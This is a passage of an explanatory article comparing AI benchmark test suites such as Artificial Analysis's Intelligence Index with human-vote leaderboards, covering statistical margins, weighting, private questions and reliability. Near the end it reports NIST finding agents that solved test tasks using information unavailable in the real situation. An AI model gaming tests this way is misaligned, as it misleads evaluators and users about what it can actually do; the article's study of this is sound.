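The obvious alternative to votes is a set of tests that an independent company runs on every model. Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best known, the Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company keeps the questions or the answers private for 60% of the index, so that developers can't easily train on them.

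| Way of gaming | Human-vote leaderboard | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| False votes | Possible if the site doesn't detect them | No votes to falsify |
| Testing many versions | Adds luck, and finds the version voters like | Providers can practise freely on public tests but not on private ones |
| Entering copies | Adds luck and shifts other models' scores | Adds luck, but other scores stay the same |
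| Tuning | Towards voters' tastes | Towards the kinds of task in the tests |

Test suites can also cover things that a visitor can't judge in a minute. One of the new coding tests measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. But the order at the top is no more certain than on Arena. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57.

Two of the science tests are small. One has 70 tasks and 15% of the weight, and the other has 40 questions and 10%. If the questions are treated as a sample of all those the company could have asked, a model that gets half of each test right has a margin of error of about 2.3 index points from these two tests alone. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a one-point lead is still too small to settle which is better.

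The weights are a matter of judgement. If one model is 8 points better than another at coding and 4 points worse at science, moving a tenth of the total weight from coding to science would lower its score relative to the other's by 1.2 points, enough to reverse a one-point lead. A buyer who only needs an agent for office work would do better to look only at the office-work part of the index.

Changing the tests can also change the gaps between models. With version 5, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The private questions may have exposed open models that had learned the public ones, or the new tests may cover tasks that those models do badly. In either case, a journalist who compared the old gap with the new one could wrongly report a sudden setback for open models.

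Tests also become less useful over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 retired tests, including several that companies quoted in launch announcements only a year or two ago. Artificial Analysis uses an AI model to check some of the answers, so its results share some of the weaknesses of Arena's automated rankings. Keeping questions private helps tests stay useful for longer but stops outsiders from checking the scores, whereas anyone can recalculate at least part of Arena's ranking from published votes.

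An evaluator's independence also has limits. Artificial Analysis's index of defensive cybersecurity skills includes tests contributed by partner companies. The partners include IBM and Nvidia, which also make AI models. A company that helps design a test knows what the test rewards, even if it never sees the final questions.

Agents can cheat in automated tests without anyone asking them to. NIST found that agents had solved some tasks by using information they wouldn't have had in the real situation the test was meant to imitate. Its staff confirmed each reported case by hand but warned that they may have missed others. An automated test may give full marks to a useless answer that a visitor to Arena would vote against.

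Neither kind of ranking usually shows how often a model fails at something it can do. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a substantial gap between what a model can do and how reliably it does it, for every model it covers. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 80% of them will almost certainly complete a task at least once in five tries, but it will succeed all five times only 33% of the time. A business that plans to run the same job every day needs the second figure, which it can measure by running the job repeatedly itself.
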